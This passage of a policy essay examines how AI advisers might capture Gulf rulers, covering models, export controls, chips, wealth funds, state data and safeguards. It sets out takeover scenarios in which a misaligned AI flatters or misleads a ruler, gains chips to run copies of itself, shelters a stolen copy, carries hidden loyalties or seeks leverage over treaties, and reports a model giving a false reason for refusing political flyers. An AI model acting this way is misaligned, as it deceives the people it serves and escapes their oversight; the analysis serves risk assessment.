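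However, a government that chooses domestic models for control gets lower quality. The larger Jais 2 model averaged 69.6 percent on four tests of Arabic culture and knowledge, only slightly ahead of the 68.6 percent scored by an Alibaba model from 2024. It can take in 8,192 tokens at a time, or roughly 6,000 English words, which is too few for a long law. A ruler who used only domestic models would probably get weaker advice on most subjects, although a weaker model may also be less able to manipulate him.

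American companies offer a compromise. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) argues that few countries can build the most capable models, and that most governments want to adapt existing ones with a developer's help. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* offers to help governments build sovereign AI "in coordination with the U.S. government". That may be the best offer available to the UAE, but it would give the country only limited sovereignty over its AI.

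### A ChatGPT for the Emirati government

In February 2026, OpenAI and G42 were designing a version of ChatGPT for the UAE government. Albergotti reported that month that it would be fluent in the local dialect and might restrict content. A person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI would fine-tune its existing model because building a new one would cost far too much. It is not publicly known whether the government now uses this version or what limits it has.

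On the day of Albergotti's report, OpenAI published its rules for local versions. In products it offers directly to consumers, localization may change the language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. If the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, it must tell the user in the answer what kind of information is missing and why. For example, ChatGPT might tell a user that it had omitted material about gay rights because of local law.

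These rules are sensible, but they may not protect ministers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, applies them only to consumer products and makes an exception for legal compliance. They probably would not cover a version built for a government. Emirati law makes it a crime to mock the state or its leaders online, so even a narrow legal exception could cover a lot of political criticism.

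Some of OpenAI's rules apply everywhere, including bans on manipulation and mass surveillance. OpenAI could presumably refuse to build a version that broke them. But if G42 wrote the standing instructions and chose the documents, OpenAI might not know that the finished system gave one-sided answers.

### How models treat criticism of the rulers

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) is the most detailed test so far that includes a Gulf ruler. The board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, asked ten commercial models for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments. It compared five places that punish criticism of the authorities, including Saudi Arabia, with five that rarely or never do. The models refused 34 percent of the requests about the restrictive places and 14 percent of those about the others.

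Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer criticizing Mohammed bin Salman, and Gemini 3 Pro refused four. Both models produced all five flyers criticizing Donald Trump and all five criticizing King Charles. Claude's explanations included the false claim that it could not make such a flyer about any political leader. Llama 4 Maverick refused only one of the five requests about the crown prince, and Grok 4 Fast did not refuse any flyer request.

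The Oversight Board asked its questions in English from an address in Australia, so the refusals were not limited to users inside Saudi Arabia. The Board could not tell whether the refusals came from the training data, the developers' rules or something else. It did not cover the UAE, and the models it tested date from 2025 and early 2026.

*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025), by contrast, used controversial or censored material from existing sources and found that the country involved had no effect on the pattern of refusals. The requests may explain the difference, since a protest flyer is a call to action and some models cited the danger to protesters.

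Also, a model that refuses to write a flyer won't necessarily give a ruler bad advice. When the Oversight Board asked whether leaders and governments had done a good job, the models that answered were about as favorable to restrictive places as to permissive ones. This is weak evidence that a US model could still tell the crown prince that a project was failing.

Gulf-built models may refuse more questions about their own rulers than about other political figures. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that Chinese models refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about others, and that two Russian models refused questions about Russian figures most often. Some of those refusals may reflect ignorance, though a model should have the most information about its own country's politicians. A comparable test of Falcon, Jais or ALLaM is hard to find. When Humain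 launched its chat service, Bloomberg raised the possibility that the company might follow Saudi censorship requests, according to Gizmodo's *Saudi AI Firm Launches Halal Chatbot*, but that was not a test result.

### When people are the danger

Many researchers worry more about people who control an obedient AI than about an AI with its own aims. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out this view in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who wants to seize or keep power by force has always needed soldiers and officials, who may refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a leader would need far fewer willing people. They warn of systems built to be loyal to one person, hidden loyalties that other users don't suspect, and a small group keeping the most capable AI to itself.

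Mohammed bin Salman already controls the government and the armed forces, so he does not need a coup. But in 2017 he needed Turki al-Sheikh and his men to hold the detainees at the Ritz-Carlton, and any of them could in principle have refused. Obedient AI would weaken that limit on him. It would also reduce the dependence on officials that Alshateri thinks restrains every modern ruler.

A hidden loyalty could also work against the ruler. Suppose an aide who manages the crown prince's AI adviser has it stress the failures of the aide's rivals whenever it summarizes their reports. The crown prince dismisses them one by one, and the aide's friends take their posts. The aide would have captured the ruler through the AI, and might need only a password to do it, whereas Sejanus needed soldiers to control the letters to Capri. In Abu Dhabi, the president's brothers can restrain him only if they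 can talk freely among themselves, so a shared system that secretly reported to one member of the family could weaken the whole group.

Nobody has shown that either government uses a system with a hidden loyalty. The many cases of courtiers capturing rulers are still good reason to take the human danger seriously. There is no known case of an AI capturing a ruler, but that doesn't make misaligned AI matter less. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* argues that a person who seized power with AI would also make it much easier for a misaligned AI to take power. He would have to trust the system to do the job, and he would have few people left to control it. The same applies to a ruler who replaces his officials with AI.

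### What tighter royal control would change

If the crown prince told every Saudi ministry to use only ALLaM, running on Humain's servers, an American company could no longer change the ministries' advice with an update. Foreign spies would also find it harder to read the ministries' questions. Humain could keep an old copy of the model and return to it if a new one behaved strangely. If the crown prince came to distrust the system, he could have it switched off the same day.

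The people who ran ALLaM would all depend on the crown prince's favor. They would know which answers he disliked and could retrain the model to avoid them without being asked. When ChatGPT became too flattering in 2025, the complaints came from members of the public, who had no reason to fear OpenAI. If ALLaM's government version began to flatter the crown prince, only his own officials would notice, and they would have good reason to keep quiet.

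The records of ministers' questions would matter too. A minister who suspected that the Royal Court could read them might never ask whether The Line would fail. The crown prince would then learn very little from the system, even though he controlled it completely.

Tighter control would also remove some expert scrutiny. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google employ large teams to look for misaligned behavior in their models, and outside researchers test the public versions. Humain would have to do most of this work itself for a private version of ALLaM. It could hire good people, but they would work for a company whose chairman was also the system's most important user.

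The UAE uses both American and domestic models, which gives its president a better chance of comparing answers. He could put the same question to ChatGPT and Jais and ask why they disagreed. But the answers would be less independent than they looked, because G42 companies helped build Jais and K2 Think and are also OpenAI's local partner. Tahnoon's staff could therefore be involved in both. Falcon would be a better second opinion if someone other than G42 ran it and chose its documents.

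## What could a misled ruler give away, and what lies outside his control?

A ruler who followed bad advice could hand over money, state data and diplomatic favors within days. He could not do the same with new advanced chips or the most capable AI models, because the US government decides who may receive the chips and American companies hold the models. An AI system seeking much more computing power would therefore eventually face US government restrictions, but one seeking money or information might never face them.

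### Computing capacity

Suppose an AI adviser persuades Mohammed bin Salman that the kingdom needs a huge economic forecast, and that one AI system should have every spare chip for a month. He chairs Humain, so its managers could reassign its own chips that evening. An engineer might wonder why a forecast needed so much hardware, but would probably not ask the crown prince. The AI system could then use the chips to run more copies of itself.

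Chips that serve foreign customers are harder to take, because the customers would notice when their programs stopped. For the planned campus in Abu Dhabi, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that the U.S. and Emirati governments would work on know-your-customer checks, which establish who is renting a provider's machines. Such checks should stop an anonymous company that asks for 10,000 chips. They would do less against an AI that worked through a real Emirati ministry, because the ministry's identity would be genuine.

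Mohamed bin Zayed could also send soldiers to seize a data center, and nobody inside could stop them. His engineers would then have the chips but not the operators' passwords, software updates or spare parts, and the US government would almost certainly block further shipments. He would be risking a planned 5 GW campus to take only what had already been built. He would risk less by hinting that the power connection for the next building might be late, which he could pass off as an engineering problem.

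Either ruler can provide land for a new site by decree. But large gas turbines and transformers often take years to arrive, and importing the chips requires American permission.

### What Washington allows

An *export license* is permission from the US government to ship controlled goods, such as advanced AI chips, to a foreign buyer. A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped how many chips most countries could buy. It exempted 18 close allies, but not Saudi Arabia or the UAE. On May 13, 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. In July 2026 a senior Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the administration no longer planned a replacement, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status, with AI Chip Access Limited* (2026). Gulf access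 to chips has depended largely on separate deals, some with single companies.

In November 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each to G42 and Humain. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that the department's export bureau would monitor compliance. This is one of the few areas in which Humain answers to anyone outside the Saudi state.

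A rack of 72 such chips draws about 140 kW, so 35,000 chips need roughly 70 MW. In September, Humain was planning for 1.9 GW by 2030, and it has since announced a higher target. American officials would have to approve about 27 batches of 35,000 chips before the crown prince had even 1.9 GW. Later batches may be larger, but each one gives those officials another chance to refuse.

The UAE received much better terms in July 2026. The Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sorts recipients as follows.

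| Recipient in the UAE | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No license needed |
| G42 and Core42 | No license needed until April 6, 2027 |
| Eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, and their subsidiaries | No license needed |
| MGX | License needed, with a promise of favorable review |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | License needed unless the department adds them to the list |

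The exemption for government agencies leaves the largest gap. A ministry acting on the president's orders could buy chips without American officials examining that purchase. It could not lawfully pass them to Mubadala or a favored contractor, because every end user must also have approval. The usual bans on military and other sensitive uses still apply, and the United States keeps an export control officer in the country to watch for diversion. Nvidia would also have to agree to the sale, and a ministry that suddenly ordered 100,000 chips would attract attention.

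G42 and Core42 will lose their exemption in April unless the department renews it or they "become U.S. companies", a phrase that the rule does not define, according to Morgan Lewis. In September, Hancock reported that G42 executives had held preliminary talks with American companies about selling them a majority stake. After such a sale, Tahnoon bin Zayed might keep his supply of chips but lose the power to direct the company that uses them. If the new owners filled most of the board seats, the sale could limit what he could give away more than any rule about AI advisers. Humain has no exemption, though Morgan Lewis expects the Emirati rule to become the model for other Gulf states.

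Neither ruler can count on the present terms for US AI exports. The Commerce Department finalized another AI export rule in mid-November 2026, after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, according to Combs (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule*. Most of the region's plans rely on Nvidia, so even a crown prince who has removed every rival at home depends on whom that company chooses to lead it. The upheaval at Nvidia could complicate those plans, Hancock (2026) wrote that week in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*.

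Washington can cut off models too. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, then allowed them back on July 1. A Gulf ministry that had built its work around either model would have lost it for 19 days. In October, an analysis on the legal site Lawfare described the government's new approach to AI models as a licensing system in practice.

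American control over an AI model is a nuisance for a foreign government that relies on it, but it could also be a safeguard. If a ruler refused to switch off an AI adviser that had captured him, the United States could make the developer do it, provided the model was American and officials in Washington knew about the problem. The United States has no such power over an open model running on chips already in Riyadh. It could block further chip sales, which would slow the system's growth but leave the adviser in place.

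### The dispute over Gulf clusters

American supporters of these sales argue that the Gulf states will build AI data centers anyway, so the United States should supply them and set conditions. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) treats the 2025 approvals as part of a wider policy of "compute diplomacy" and argues that they set a precedent for how Washington regulates such deals. G42's switch from Chinese to American suppliers is good evidence for the supporters' view. Talal Al Kaissi, chief executive of Core42, has argued that the July rule strengthens AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). He has an obvious commercial interest, but an American company that operates a site can at least see who uses it.

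Critics doubt that the conditions will hold. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports that some fear G42 will rent its new computing power to Beijing. Customs officers could not catch this, because the chips would stay in the building. Senator Warren has attacked the rule on national security grounds.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, objected more broadly to large training clusters in the Middle East. In a message to his staff that leaked to WIRED in July 2025, he argued that authoritarian governments could use them to gain military power or leverage over democracies. Theft is also a danger, because a cluster that runs a frontier model holds the model's weights. A thief who copied the weights could keep them even after the United States cut off the chips.

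Much of the argument depends on whether China could fill the orders if the United States refused. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and would sell most of them in China. If he was right, the Gulf states had no real Chinese alternative for clusters of this size, and Washington could have asked for more. Chinese output has probably grown since then, so the supporters' case may be stronger now than when the deals began.

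The other disagreement is about what would happen if a host government turned against its American operators. No Gulf ruler has tried to seize such a site, and the threat of losing future chips should deter a sensible one. The threat is less likely to work if the ruler's adviser has persuaded him that Washington is bluffing.

The clusters both reduce and increase exposure to capture by AI. American engineers on site could notice a strange order that local staff would obey, though they see only what happens on their own machines. But a larger cluster also gives a misaligned AI more to gain. On balance, a cluster operated by Americans looks safer than the same chips run by Humain alone, and a smaller cluster looks safer than either.

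### What the war with Iran did

After Iranian strikes hit its data centers in the UAE and Bahrain in March 2026, Amazon reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting, and urged customers to move their work to other regions. The strikes also disrupted local businesses that relied on the data centers. These sites were part of Amazon's ordinary cloud, and neither G42 nor Humain has announced damage to its AI clusters.

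Delays are harder to establish. Humain says its timetable has not changed, as Hancock reported, but its first phase at Neom is not due until late 2027, so the claim is hard to check yet. The Emirati plan to disperse the campus is clearer evidence that the war has had an effect. Several guarded sites cost more than one open site and take longer to connect.

An Iranian attack drone costs perhaps $50,000, while a fully equipped gigawatt cluster costs at least $50 billion by Huang's estimate, a million times as much, though one drone would destroy only a small part of it. Tenants need a second site abroad in case of an attack, and insurers and lenders will charge for the risk. The clusters are therefore worth less to their owners, at least until the region looks calmer.

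A misaligned AI would also have reason to avoid keeping its only copy within range of Iranian missiles. The Gulf's money would be more useful to it, because it could spend that on computing elsewhere. Putting some Emirati sites underground would protect them from Iran, but also from anyone who later needed to stop a dangerous system by force. An attacker could still disconnect the sites by cutting their power lines or network cables.

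### Sovereign capital

Saudi Arabia can move large sums quickly. In March and April 2020, after share prices crashed, the central bank transferred $40 billion of its foreign reserves to the Public Investment Fund, which bought shares in companies such as Boeing and Disney. The finance minister told the public in late May, so nobody outside the government had a chance to object before the money moved. The investment did well and may have been based on good advice, but a transfer based on bad advice could have gone through in the same way.

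Today PIF has less money available for such purchases because most of its money is in Saudi projects and companies that it cannot sell quickly. Abu Dhabi has more available, and its largest fund, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, could sell several billion dollars of listed shares in a day without much effect on prices. The president would have to give the order through Tahnoon, who oversees the fund, and other relatives run Mubadala and L'imad. Each of them could ask for a reason or delay the order, which PIF's directors cannot safely do.

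Foreign governments can stop some payments. In 2022 Western countries froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, and Gulf funds hold much of their wealth in the same countries. The US Committee on Foreign Investment also examines foreign purchases of sensitive companies, and its review and investigation can take 90 days. Some buyers of businesses with critical technology must notify the committee in advance. The law firm Morgan Lewis thinks the July rule may spare the UAE government from some of these filings, though not G42 or Core42.

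These checks screen for hostile states and dangerous technology. They would probably not catch a ruler putting $100 million a year into an unknown Abu Dhabi AI company on an AI adviser's recommendation. The sum is 0.01 percent of a trillion-dollar fund, and many honest start-ups lose as much.

### Shares in AI developers

Gulf investors have bought shares in all three American developers in the table, which lists purchases that the companies or the press have disclosed. The investors may have sold some of the shares since.

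| Developer | Gulf investor | Date | Amount | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | MGX | October 2024 and later rounds | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI | MGX and other Emirati investors | November 2026 | Several billion dollars expected | Undisclosed |
| Anthropic | Mubadala | March 2024 | About $500 million | None |
| Anthropic | MGX | February 2026 | Undisclosed part of a $30 billion round | Undisclosed |
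| xAI | Kingdom Holding | 2024 | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Undisclosed |
| xAI | MGX | December 2024 and January 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| xAI | Humain | Announced February 2026 | $3 billion | Undisclosed |

Mubadala bought its Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, in a sale for which Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. When Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, Humain's xAI shares became SpaceX shares. Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, whom the crown prince detained at the Ritz-Carlton in 2017, owns most of Kingdom Holding, and PIF has owned about 17 percent of it since 2022. The crown prince may therefore have some influence over Kingdom Holding's stake too.

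OpenAI's latest funding round gave Emirati investors an unusually large part. In September, OpenAI set out to raise as much as $30 billion at a valuation of up to $1.5 trillion, and by early October it was in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and the American asset manager BlackRock, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (2026). By November 6 it had closed only $11 billion, with money from MGX and SoftBank, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026).

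A group of Emirati investors including MGX was expected to put several billion dollars into OpenAI's new funding round and become its largest investor, according to TMTPost's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方*. SoftBank and the American fund Coatue were each discussing only several hundred million. The talks overlapped with OpenAI's four agreements in Abu Dhabi. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) described both the agreements and the possible funding. The same ruling family was behind both, though the timing does not show that one depended on the other.

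The shares themselves bring very little control. An investment of $5 billion would buy 0.4 percent of OpenAI, and a nonprofit foundation appoints the company's board. At Anthropic, a trust whose members own no shares can elect most of the directors. Musk holds most of the votes at SpaceX. None of these stakes would let a Gulf ruler demand a model's weights or decide how it was trained.

A fund without votes can still influence a developer that will want more money later. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) reports that Amodei, in his leaked message, worried that the hope of future investment would give Gulf investors "soft power" and make their requests harder to refuse. He also acknowledged the ethical problem of taking money that could enrich dictators. But he thought the region could supply $100 billion or more, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to keep up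 with its rivals without some of it. He planned to seek purely financial investment, see how much he could get without conditions, and say no if the investors asked for more.

Whether that works depends on how badly a developer needs the money. OpenAI had to lower both its target and its price in the fall of 2026, which gave its largest investor more leverage to ask for favors than it would have had in a boom. But several billion dollars is a small part of what OpenAI has raised, and any of these companies could get capital from other sources by going public.

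Saudi Arabia openly wants more than a financial return from its investments. Humain plans an international venture fund of at least $10 billion that will back only companies that agree to use Saudi data centers or employ people in the kingdom. "We don't do passive investments," Amin said, according to Hancock. These are ordinary business conditions, and there is no public evidence that a Gulf investor has changed how a frontier developer trains its models. For now, the Gulf states' stakes in these developers look mainly like financial investments that also help the states attract customers and partners.

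A captured ruler might still use them. His AI adviser could suggest that MGX invest again only if the developer provides a version of the model with fewer restrictions for government use. The developer could refuse, and probably would if the request sounded dangerous, but a request for "fewer delays in emergencies" would sound reasonable.

### State data and surveillance

No American license protects the information these governments hold about their residents. Most adults in Saudi Arabia use the Absher app for passports, driving licenses and other business with the interior ministry. SDAIA's Tawakkalna app, which began as a pandemic permit system, now holds digital identity documents. The UAE takes fingerprints from nearly every adult resident for its identity card, and a national program that G42's health business helps lead has collected hundreds of thousands of DNA samples.

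Both states also watch public places closely. Abu Dhabi has run a citywide camera network called Falcon Eye since about 2016, and Dubai's police use facial recognition in a system called Oyoon. Saudi agents recruited two Twitter employees in 2014 and 2015 to obtain private information about the kingdom's critics, including who ran anonymous accounts. An American jury convicted one of the employees in 2022. An AI adviser acting to keep its position would have a similar reason to identify officials who complained about it.

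Suppose the crown prince orders SDAIA to give an AI system a copy of the central population records to help it plan schools and hospitals. At one megabyte for each of about 35 million residents, enough for basic details and a photograph, the file would be 35 terabytes. A fast office connection of 10 gigabits per second could copy it in about eight hours. SDAIA's staff would be unlikely to refuse him, since he chairs its board. Saudi data law makes exceptions for security, and the Emirati law does not cover government data.

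Messy record-keeping has been some protection, because ministries store information in different formats, spell names differently and guard their own databases. SDAIA has spent years connecting these systems, and the UAE created its AI and Data Authority partly to do the same. Connecting them improves government services, but it also means that one order could release data that twenty departments once had to cooperate to provide.

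The UAE president's brothers might learn of such an order, because several of them depend on the same records. But they could do little once the copy existed, since a government can replace passports and passwords but not its citizens' fingerprints or DNA.

### Diplomatic influence

Gulf rulers can also change other countries' circumstances quickly. In March 2020, after Russia refused to reduce oil production, Saudi Arabia cut its prices sharply and prepared to flood the market. On the next trading day the price of oil fell by about a quarter. The price war hurt the Saudi budget immediately, which gave the crown prince a reason to reconsider, and the two countries agreed to a truce a month later under heavy pressure from Trump. The blockade of Qatar, which Saudi Arabia and the UAE began overnight in June 2017, hurt him less and took three and a half years to end.

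The UAE can also offer computing power to other governments. G42 signed an agreement to install an AI supercomputer in India, according to *India-UAE pact challenges dominance of American tech giants* (Ghosh, 2026). The machine will use chips from Cerebras, so although the UAE can propose such a project quickly, delivering it depends on an American supplier and American export rules.

An AI system might seek a favor that the ruler could grant with almost no sacrifice. If other governments were negotiating rules for dangerous AI systems, he could refuse to sign them, or promise that data centers in his country would face no foreign inspectors. His foreign minister could announce either decision the same day. Allies could argue with him, and the United States could threaten his chip supply, but they would have to treat the decision as his government's sincere position because they would have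 no way to tell that the idea came from an AI adviser.

### What a decree could move within days

| Asset | Within days | Slower, or only with outside consent |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | Chips that Humain or G42 owns and runs for itself; land | New chips; American models; machines that serve foreign customers |
| Sovereign capital | Cash, promises of investment and some listed shares | Private companies and property; takeovers that foreign regulators review |
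| Stakes in developers | An offer of more money | Control over training or model weights |
| State data | Copies of connected databases; access to cameras | Records that departments still keep separately |
| Diplomatic influence | Oil prices, public positions and broken relations | Treaties, trust and technology that uses American parts |

The Emirati president would usually need a brother or his son to carry out the orders in the middle column, and that relative could question him. The Saudi crown prince would need only officials he can dismiss.

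The speed of a ruler's decisions matters less when he can reverse them. If the crown prince discovered after a week that an AI adviser had misled him, he could take back the chips, cancel most of the investments and raise the price of oil, but he could not be sure of deleting every copy of the population records.

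## Are these two states more exposed than others, and what would reduce the exposure?

Saudi Arabia and the UAE are probably more exposed to capture by AI than most states, because few other rulers have so much money to spend on AI and face so few people who can stop them. Qatar comes close, and China may be more exposed than either. Several safeguards would cost very little, but most depend on the ruler wanting them.

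### Four states for comparison

The table adds Qatar, Eritrea, China and Sweden. Eritrea is a poor personalist state on the Red Sea with hardly any AI, and Sweden is a democracy whose prime minister has admitted to asking chatbots for advice.

| State | Who holds power | AI near the rulers | What the rulers control | Who could correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | The crown prince, who controls every armed force | SDAIA's analyses; his own use is unknown | A fund of about $900 billion | His father, aged 90 |
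| UAE | The president and his full brothers | An AI adviser to the Cabinet | A fund of about $1 trillion, among others | The brothers, informally |
| Qatar | The emir, whose father overthrew his own father in 1995 | A five-year contract with the American company Scale AI for government services | A fund of more than $500 billion | His relatives; a 2024 referendum ended elections to the advisory council |
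| Eritrea | Isaias Afwerki, president since 1993 without a national election | None known | A very small economy | Nobody obvious; he jailed 11 senior critics in 2001 |
| China | Xi Jinping, who had presidential term limits removed in 2018 | AI assistants in local government; Xi's own use is unknown | Makers of AI chips and leading open models | The party leadership, which he has filled with allies |
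| Sweden | A prime minister who needs parliament's tolerance | ChatGPT, for second opinions in 2025 | Pension funds whose investments ministers may not direct | Parliament, which passed a no-confidence vote in 2021 |

The column on AI is the least reliable because nobody outside their offices knows whether Xi, Qatar's emir or Mohammed bin Salman asks an AI system anything. Eritrea has no independent press, so the lack of reports of AI use by its leader is weak evidence that he doesn't use it.

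Eritrea has the most concentrated power in the table, but an AI that captured President Isaias would gain an army and two ports and almost no chips or cash. In Sweden, by contrast, AI is known to be close to the prime minister but would have little to gain. The constitution forbids ministers to tell a government agency how to decide an individual case, such as a building permit application, so an AI that won over the prime minister would not gain control of those decisions.

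Qatar is the closest match to these two states. In December 2025 its sovereign wealth fund set up a national AI company, Qai, which announced a $20 billion joint venture with the Canadian investor Brookfield. Qatar has nothing on the scale of Abu Dhabi's planned campus and is not known to have an AI adviser in its cabinet. It is probably somewhat less exposed for now, but it could become as exposed within a few years.

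China is the hardest case to judge. Xi's papers pass through the party's General Office, which a close ally runs, much as a Saudi king's papers pass through the Royal Court. Party elders forced out two general secretaries in the 1980s, but they have no equivalent today. An AI system could also gain far more by capturing Xi than by capturing a Gulf ruler, because China has the world's second-largest economy and a domestic AI industry that Washington cannot switch off. China's exposure could therefore be greater even if Xi were several times harder to influence.

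### Suspicious rulers, relatives and partners

Mohammed bin Salman locked up his own cousins, so he may seem hard for an adviser to persuade. Harari argues in the Spotmedia interview that dictators have every reason to avoid building anything that is stronger than they are and beyond their control. If Mohammed bin Salman agrees, he may avoid relying on AI systems.

But he has relied heavily on people he thought harmless. Saud al-Qahtani and Turki al-Sheikh rose because they had no soldiers or royal blood and owed their positions to him. An AI system may look like the ideal servant of this kind because it cannot form family ties with his royal rivals. Suspicion can also lead a ruler to reject good information. Stalin trusted almost nobody, and in 1941 he dismissed repeated warnings from his own spies that Germany was about to invade.

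Relatives and foreign partners offer better protection, but only against decisions they can see. In November 2017 Lebanon's prime minister, Saad Hariri, announced his resignation on television from Riyadh, where the Saudi authorities were widely believed to be holding him. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, flew to Riyadh within a week, and a month after the announcement Hariri withdrew his resignation. Foreign pressure can therefore make the crown prince back down. But foreign leaders would not intervene over a slightly overoptimistic briefing on data centers, which they would be unlikely to see.

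This objection is much stronger in Abu Dhabi, where the president's brothers are close enough to notice smaller things. But it would weaken considerably if they all relied on summaries from the same AI system.

### Too small, or the wrong target?

Saudi Arabia and the UAE together have about 46 million people and produce roughly 1.5 percent of the world's economic output, so a very capable AI might have no use for either state.

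Their rulers can, however, spend money more freely than the leaders of much larger countries. In the winter of 2018–19, part of the US government shut down for 35 days because Congress would not give President Trump $5.7 billion for a border wall, and he still did not get the money. The Saudi government announced its $40 billion transfer to the Public Investment Fund in 2020 only after the money had moved. A Gulf ruler would be a more useful ally than an American president to an AI that wanted money without a public argument.

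The objection that the heads of frontier developers are better targets than the rulers of either state is largely right. They control the model weights and the largest training clusters, and their employees already use the company's AI systems all day. The checks on them can also fail. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Anyone with a limited budget for preventing capture should probably spend more of it on the developers than on the Gulf.

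But an AI system can run as many copies at once, so it need not choose one target. The Gulf might be most useful to it as a backup location. If a developer discovered that its model was misaligned and shut it down, a stolen copy would need chips, electricity and a government that refused to hand it over. A ruler who already trusted the model could provide all three, at least until the chips wore out.

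### Are central decisions easier to correct?

Defenders of strong central government can argue that rulers who can act quickly can also undo their mistakes sooner. The UAE plans to introduce AI agents in phases, based on continuous assessments of their performance and impact, according to The National's *UAE to launch new AI-powered government model within two years* (2026). If a licensing agent performed badly, the prime minister could suspend it the same day without asking a parliament.

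Recent Saudi history partly supports both sides. In September 2016 the government cut public employees' allowances to save money. The cut was very unpopular, and the king restored the allowances seven months later. In March 2015 Mohammed bin Salman, then the new defense minister, led the kingdom into Yemen's civil war. Saudi officials reportedly expected the war to last weeks, but it took seven years to reach a truce that held. The UAE had also joined the war and withdrew most of its troops in 2019.

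Every public employee could see the pay cut, and reversing it cost only money, whereas ending the war meant admitting that it had failed. Bad advice from an AI adviser would often be more like the war, because its results may take years to appear and the ruler may have praised the system in public. The UAE's earlier withdrawal from the war suggests that how quickly a state reverses a mistake depends on the ruler and his circle as well as on how centralized the state is.

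### The governments' own case

Both governments have good reasons to use AI. SDAIA's Estishraf platform has produced more than 1,900 studies for over 130 government bodies and identified over 55 billion riyals (about $15 billion) in possible savings or revenue, according to the OECD's *Estishraf* (2026). Its analysts used traffic data to find dangerous stretches of road. Road deaths fell from 28.8 per 100,000 people in 2016 to fewer than 10. Saudi Arabia also tightened traffic enforcement in those years, so AI accounts for only part of the decline, but even a small part would mean many lives saved.

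Estishraf also lets officials test a policy before they adopt it. For pension reform, its analysts used microsimulation, which applies a proposed rule to thousands of individual records to see who would gain or lose. Few ministries could do this work well by hand. The OECD entry reports difficulties, including poor data and incompatible records.

AI may also give a ruler bad news that his officials would hide. If a minister reports that a training program is a success, an analyst can compare the trainees' records with their later wages and find that it made no difference. That could be a real improvement in a country where critics go to prison. The Saudi economy ministry has also opened a tool called INSAIGHTS to researchers and ordinary users as well as officials, according to its *Ministry of Economy and Planning launches the beta version*, so outsiders can check at least some official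 figures.

The Emirati argument is more about speed. Maryam al-Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary-general, said in January that the government had updated 90 percent of federal legislation and now wanted AI to help produce better laws faster. She insisted that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human", according to the UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026). Middle East AI News' *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project* (2026) reported that in August the government adopted the principle "human leads, AI enables" for AI in policy and strategy.

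Saudi officials take a similar position. In September, SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, warned of the risks of letting AI systems make influential decisions without enough oversight, though he added that the aim was not to slow innovation, according to Al-Eqtisadiah. In November the kingdom's envoy told the UN Security Council that human oversight should remain a fundamental principle, and called for clear disclosure of AI systems' capabilities, limits and risks (Obaid, 2026, *Saudi Arabia calls for continued human oversight over AI advances at UN*). The Saudi government has not disclosed these for any AI system used to advise the crown prince.

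The UAE's prime minister has sounded less cautious, saying in April that AI "analyses, decides, executes", according to Khaleej Times' *Sheikh Mohammed announces 50% of UAE govt services to run on AI* (2026). He was talking about government services, so he and al-Hammadi may have had different tasks in mind. An AI agent could renew a driving license while ministers still decided policy.

If ministers make every policy decision themselves, no AI is governing in their place. Capture would still be possible, because a captured ruler also makes his own decisions, as Tiberius did on Capri.

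### Safeguards a monarch might accept

A Gulf ruler is unlikely to accept an elected parliament that could overrule him, but he might accept checks on his AI adviser, because he would be the one it misled. Gulf rulers have long worried about disloyal servants, but turning that worry into routine checks is difficult. Computer Weekly's *UAE’s push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability* (2026) reports that experts interviewed about the UAE's plans warned that its rules must move from policy documents into everyday controls.

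The ruler could ask one or two trusted people to report to him without using AI at any stage. They would read original documents, talk to engineers and factory owners, and brief him in person. Only the ruler can set this up, but he could do it immediately, and it would cost only a few salaries.

Both states already have something similar in the *majlis*, a gathering where people can bring requests or complaints to a ruler or senior official. It suits personal grievances better than investment policy, and courtiers can influence who gets in. Petitioners may also use a chatbot to write their complaints.

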